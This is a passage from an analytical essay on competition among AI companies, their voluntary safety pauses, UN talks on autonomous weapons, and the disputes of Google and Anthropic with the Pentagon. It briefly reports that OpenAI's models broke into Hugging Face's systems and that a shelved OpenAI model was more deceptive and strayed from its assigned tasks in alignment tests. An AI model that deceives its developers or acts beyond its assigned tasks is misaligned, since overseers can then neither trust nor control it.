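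By publishing its perplexity results, OpenAI shows rivals how close they are to it. In the race model, this information can make a close race more dangerous. But companies can't define a limit without a shared measure, so they would have to accept that risk to set one.

The model does not include contracts, but it can be used to estimate the value of one. With a capability gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff without a pact is 0.6 and the rival's is 0.3. If both must take full precautions, these rise to 1 and 0.5. But the rival could get almost 0.7 by secretly cutting its own safety to just under 0.7 and winning. The leader has no reason to cheat, because it wins anyway. A pact would therefore need to monitor the trailing companies most closely, and these may be smaller, foreign or outside the pact altogether.

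Several assumptions may make the model too pessimistic about the AI industry. It has one race and one winner, while AI companies release new systems every few months and share the market. It leaves out customers, courts and regulators, so an unsafe team faces no penalty until the final disaster. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some safety work makes a product more useful. A single winner becomes more realistic if AI that improves itself lets one company pull permanently ahead, the possibility that worries OpenAI and Anthropic most.

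### How far the companies are racing

The companies have delayed their own work, which they would not do if only winning the race mattered to them. OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) in August 2026, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error that makes models better at tasks. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored work. OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

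OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its assigned tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

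This is good evidence against a pure race, but companies could still be racing. Customers do not want a deceptive model that strays from its task, so a company worried only about sales might have held it back too. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over earlier incidents. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed it by weeks. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a company may show some caution of this kind if it has a lead or does not regard a rival's success as a catastrophe. None of these pauses obliged anyone else to stop, and each company decides when its own pause ends.

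Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation when it dropped its commitment to pause, which is part of the evidence for a race. Companies that stayed out of the Accord do not have even a moral obligation to follow it. Trump describes the contest as one with China in which there will probably be no second place, and this makes it harder for American companies to argue for restraint that Chinese companies do not share.

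Some Chinese developers take safety measures. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above the previous model's 33 per cent, The Next Web reported. Moonshot then published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch the model off or monitor its use, so it could not apply many of the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic want everyone to adopt.

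Investors also push against limits, though less clearly. When AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, Reuters reported that investors feared the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. They also worried about whether the industry could keep financing its spending and whether it would earn enough in return. Shareholders worried about returns might welcome an agreement that let every company spend less, as the naval powers' taxpayers did in 1922. But antitrust law forbids pacts whose purpose is to protect profits.

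## Autonomous weapons: states negotiating a treaty and firms setting their own limits

Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 the parties to a UN weapons convention gave themselves two more years to draft rules, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. Most limits set by AI companies concern their own models, but Google and Anthropic have also tried to limit what armies may do with them. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Two months before the UN talks were extended, a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

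### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon uses sensors and software to find and attack a target that fits a set description, without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know which target it will hit, or when or where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. A drone that a pilot steers by remote control is not autonomous. An autonomous weapon does not need AI. Israel's decades-old Harpy, for example, circles over an area and dives at enemy radars when it detects their signals.

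Diplomats in Geneva have worked from a similar definition. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, describes weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

The general laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Some governments think these laws are enough, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagrees for two reasons. The first is that users cannot reliably predict what an autonomous weapon will do, which supports banning the unpredictable ones and restricting the rest. The second is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, which supports banning every autonomous weapon that targets people, however accurate it is. Georgia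 Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, said the second problem is "not something that you can fix with better technology", according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

Armies have a strong reason to use drones that can attack without an operator. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish an attack by itself keeps working when the link fails. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one, although manufacturers still expect a person to decide whether to strike. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

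Any limit on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. The same drone can wait for a person's approval or strike without it, depending on its software. Inspectors who examined the software would also learn how to jam or deceive the drone, a severe case of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Monitoring how armies use the weapons is nearly as hard, because public information often does not show how involved a person was in a particular attack.

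### Thirteen years of talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

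Experts began meeting informally on autonomous weapons in 2014, and the parties set up the formal expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed that states should limit the types of targets such weapons attack and how long and how widely they operate. It also agreed that states must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law, which changed little because using such a weapon was already illegal.

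At the 2021 review conference, most countries wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support. Two years later the parties gave the group a more specific task, which UN (2025) documents quote in full. The table compares it with the 2021 and 2026 instructions.

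| Year | Task | Time allowed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures | 10 days of meetings in 2022 | No commitment to new law |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | 30 days of meetings from 2024 to 2026 | Left open |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus | Two years | Left open, but the group is to make a recommendation |

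The group adopted its set of elements in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Reaching consensus required concessions, however. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Campaigners had wanted much more. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) criticised the draft in August for not addressing a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

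### What the November conference agreed

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked states to conclude a treaty by the end of that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating one within a year, while the United States proposed spending five years on nonbinding guidelines. The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November.

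The parties agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus within two years. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

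Nakamitsu is right that the task has advanced, since the group must now draft an instrument rather than list its possible parts. But the parties have again postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding, and the consensus rule gives opponents two chances to block a treaty. They can hold up the text, or let it pass and then insist that it remain voluntary.

Russia led the opposition. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report, Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and diplomats told *The Guardian* that it stalled deliberately and did not act in good faith. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) had called the expert group, where Russia has a veto, "the best forum" for the subject.

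Russia could have let other states negotiate a protocol and then declined to accept it, so its resistance suggests that it expected the protocol to affect it anyway. A treaty that most countries joined would make the weapons less acceptable and countries less willing to buy from their makers. If states came to treat its rules as customary law, the rules might eventually bind countries that had not joined.

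The United States also opposed binding rules, but the diplomats said its delegates looked for a compromise. American officials noted that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the proposed five-year period, pointing out that governments have concluded treaties in 15 months.

China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but it gives up little by taking that position. In 2021 it favoured a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on building them, and in 2018 it had proposed a definition that covered only weapons nobody could stop once they started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would leave most real autonomous weapons legal.

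Ukraine also supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, although it is fighting a war with increasingly autonomous drones and claims to have suspended the landmine ban. A protocol that bound Russia would help Ukraine, whereas the mine ban binds Ukraine but not Russia. Ukraine also risked little by taking this position while Russia was blocking the talks, so the position is weak evidence of what Ukraine would sign.

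More than 100 states at the conference wanted new law, though European support was mixed. Antena 3 lists European and NATO countries among those that backed a protocol or were open to one, but it also reports that Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea, all arms developers, preferred a nonbinding agreement.

### Ways round the veto

Article 8 of the Convention lets a state propose a new protocol without waiting for consensus. The state sends a written proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all parties for their views. If a majority agree, now at least 65, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots reported in August that 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. That would be enough to require a conference, but some of those governments may not want to override Russia or the United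 States.

Article 8 requires such a conference to adopt protocols the same way as the Convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore claim a veto over the final text, even if it could not stop the conference from meeting.

The UN General Assembly offers another route, because a minority cannot block its votes. Its resolutions do not bind states, but it can call a conference to write a treaty, as it did for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023:

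- In 2023, 152 states voted in favour and 4 against.
- In 2024 the vote was 166 to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against.
- In 2025 it was 164 to 6, as the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) shows.
- In October 2026, 163 voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). That vote was in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

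The Assembly has not yet opened treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) blames a small number of states, "notably the United States", for keeping a mandate out of the 2024 resolution, which provided only for informal consultations. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that officials from 96 countries attended these in New York in May 2025. The United States did not vote against the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, but it voted against those of 2025 and 2026, after a change of administration. Both administrations opposed a negotiating mandate, so the new one hardened an existing position.

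Going through the UN General Assembly would probably bring more signatories but fewer of the main builders of these weapons. The usual precedent is the mine ban, which its supporters wrote without the great powers, as happened with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The arms trade treaty is a more hopeful example. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. Russia stayed out and the United States signed but never ratified, though China joined in 2020.

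Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, told Reuters in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Convention's parties could not agree. Le Poidevin, who reported the remark, noted that European countries were leaving the landmine ban at the time over threats from Russia. Those departures show the danger of a treaty that the main builders of autonomous weapons don't join. Poland or Estonia could sign a ban on these weapons, but they would have to fight Russian drones without similar ones of their own, and they have already left the landmine ban to avoid that kind of disadvantage.

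A treaty without the main builders of autonomous weapons would still do some good, because these weapons are much easier to obtain than nuclear ones. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told KPBS that individuals, armed groups and criminals can buy or even build some of them. If the treaty required each party to ban private production and sales, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons, it could slow that spread in the countries that joined. The treaty would do the least in wars between well-equipped armies.

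### Google's pledge

Google's limits began with a protest by its own staff. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. In the spring of 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". Google decided not to renew the contract. In June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles under which Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance that violated international norms. He said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

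That October Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. The pledge therefore cost Google possible revenue, but the Pentagon still had enough suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft stayed in the competition, and other companies continued the work on Maven.

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that companies were competing for leadership in AI in a difficult geopolitical climate, and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer rules out weapons. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200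 million each. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the system is not meant for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Nobody outside the company could have enforced it, so it depended entirely on the employees who had demanded it.

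### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wrote its own limits into its 2025 contract with the Pentagon, which used Claude on classified networks but could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told the Pentagon to write AI contracts that allowed any lawful use. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such terms. He threatened that if it refused, he would either compel it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, or declare it a supply-chain risk.

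Amodei refused on 26 February. He said that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to choose targets without a person. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble scattered, legally available records into a picture of anyone's life. He also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two limits had not affected any government mission.

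The Pentagon replied that elected officials and commanders, not a supplier, should decide how the country fights. It had no plans to use Claude for either purpose, and argued that the law and its own policies were sufficient safeguards. In court, the government added that Anthropic could change or restrict its model during an operation. The Pentagon's concern about vague terms was also reasonable. Diplomats have spent 13 years debating what "autonomous" means, and a commander would not want to discover during a war that the supplier interpreted the word differently.

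These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but weaker reasons for declaring Anthropic a danger. Congress passed the supply-chain laws mainly to keep out products that an enemy might sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Any supplier that updates its own model could alter it, including those that replaced Anthropic. The government's best answer is that Anthropic had shown a motive to interfere, since it was the company that objected to some possible military uses.

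On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. In California, a federal judge blocked one designation in March, and in August the court found it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other 2–1 on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

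Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. The two rulings can both be in force because they concern different laws, so the Washington designation remains despite Anthropic's win in California.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's decision. Sam Altman said it included the same two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. But the agreement allowed all lawful uses and tied the principles largely to existing law and policy, which the government can change. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not ban such weapons. After criticism, OpenAI amended the agreement to strengthen its wording on surveillance.

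### What a refusal costs a state and a firm

In the same year, Russia and Anthropic each rejected a position on autonomous weapons that most of the other parties involved had accepted.

| | Russia in Geneva | Anthropic in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What it refused | A mandate to negotiate binding limits | To drop its own limits from a contract |
| Who could overrule it | Nobody | Its own government, subject to the courts |
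| Penalty | None | A ban on federal use and a supply-chain-risk designation |
| How the others responded | They accepted a weaker text | A rival took on the work |

As a sovereign state, Russia could not be bound by a treaty without its consent, and the consensus rule also let it stop other states from starting negotiations. Anthropic had a right not to sell on the Pentagon's terms, and the US Constitution protected its speech, but neither gave it a right to the government's business. Anthropic kept its limits, but they no longer restrained the Pentagon, which had turned to other suppliers.

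A firm's refusal prevents an army from getting a weapon only if every other capable supplier also refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four companies could do the work and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is about 6 per cent. Even if each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the army finds a supplier 59 per cent of the time. The companies could make a unanimous refusal more likely by agreeing to refuse together, but the antitrust law that discourages a joint slowdown would discourage that as well. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers went on selling to the Pentagon.

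If the United States accepted a protocol requiring human control, or if Congress passed a law requiring it, Anthropic's limit would apply to all the government's suppliers, and no company would lose a contract by observing it. The American government voted against negotiating such rules in October 2026, while it was defending its penalty against Anthropic in court.
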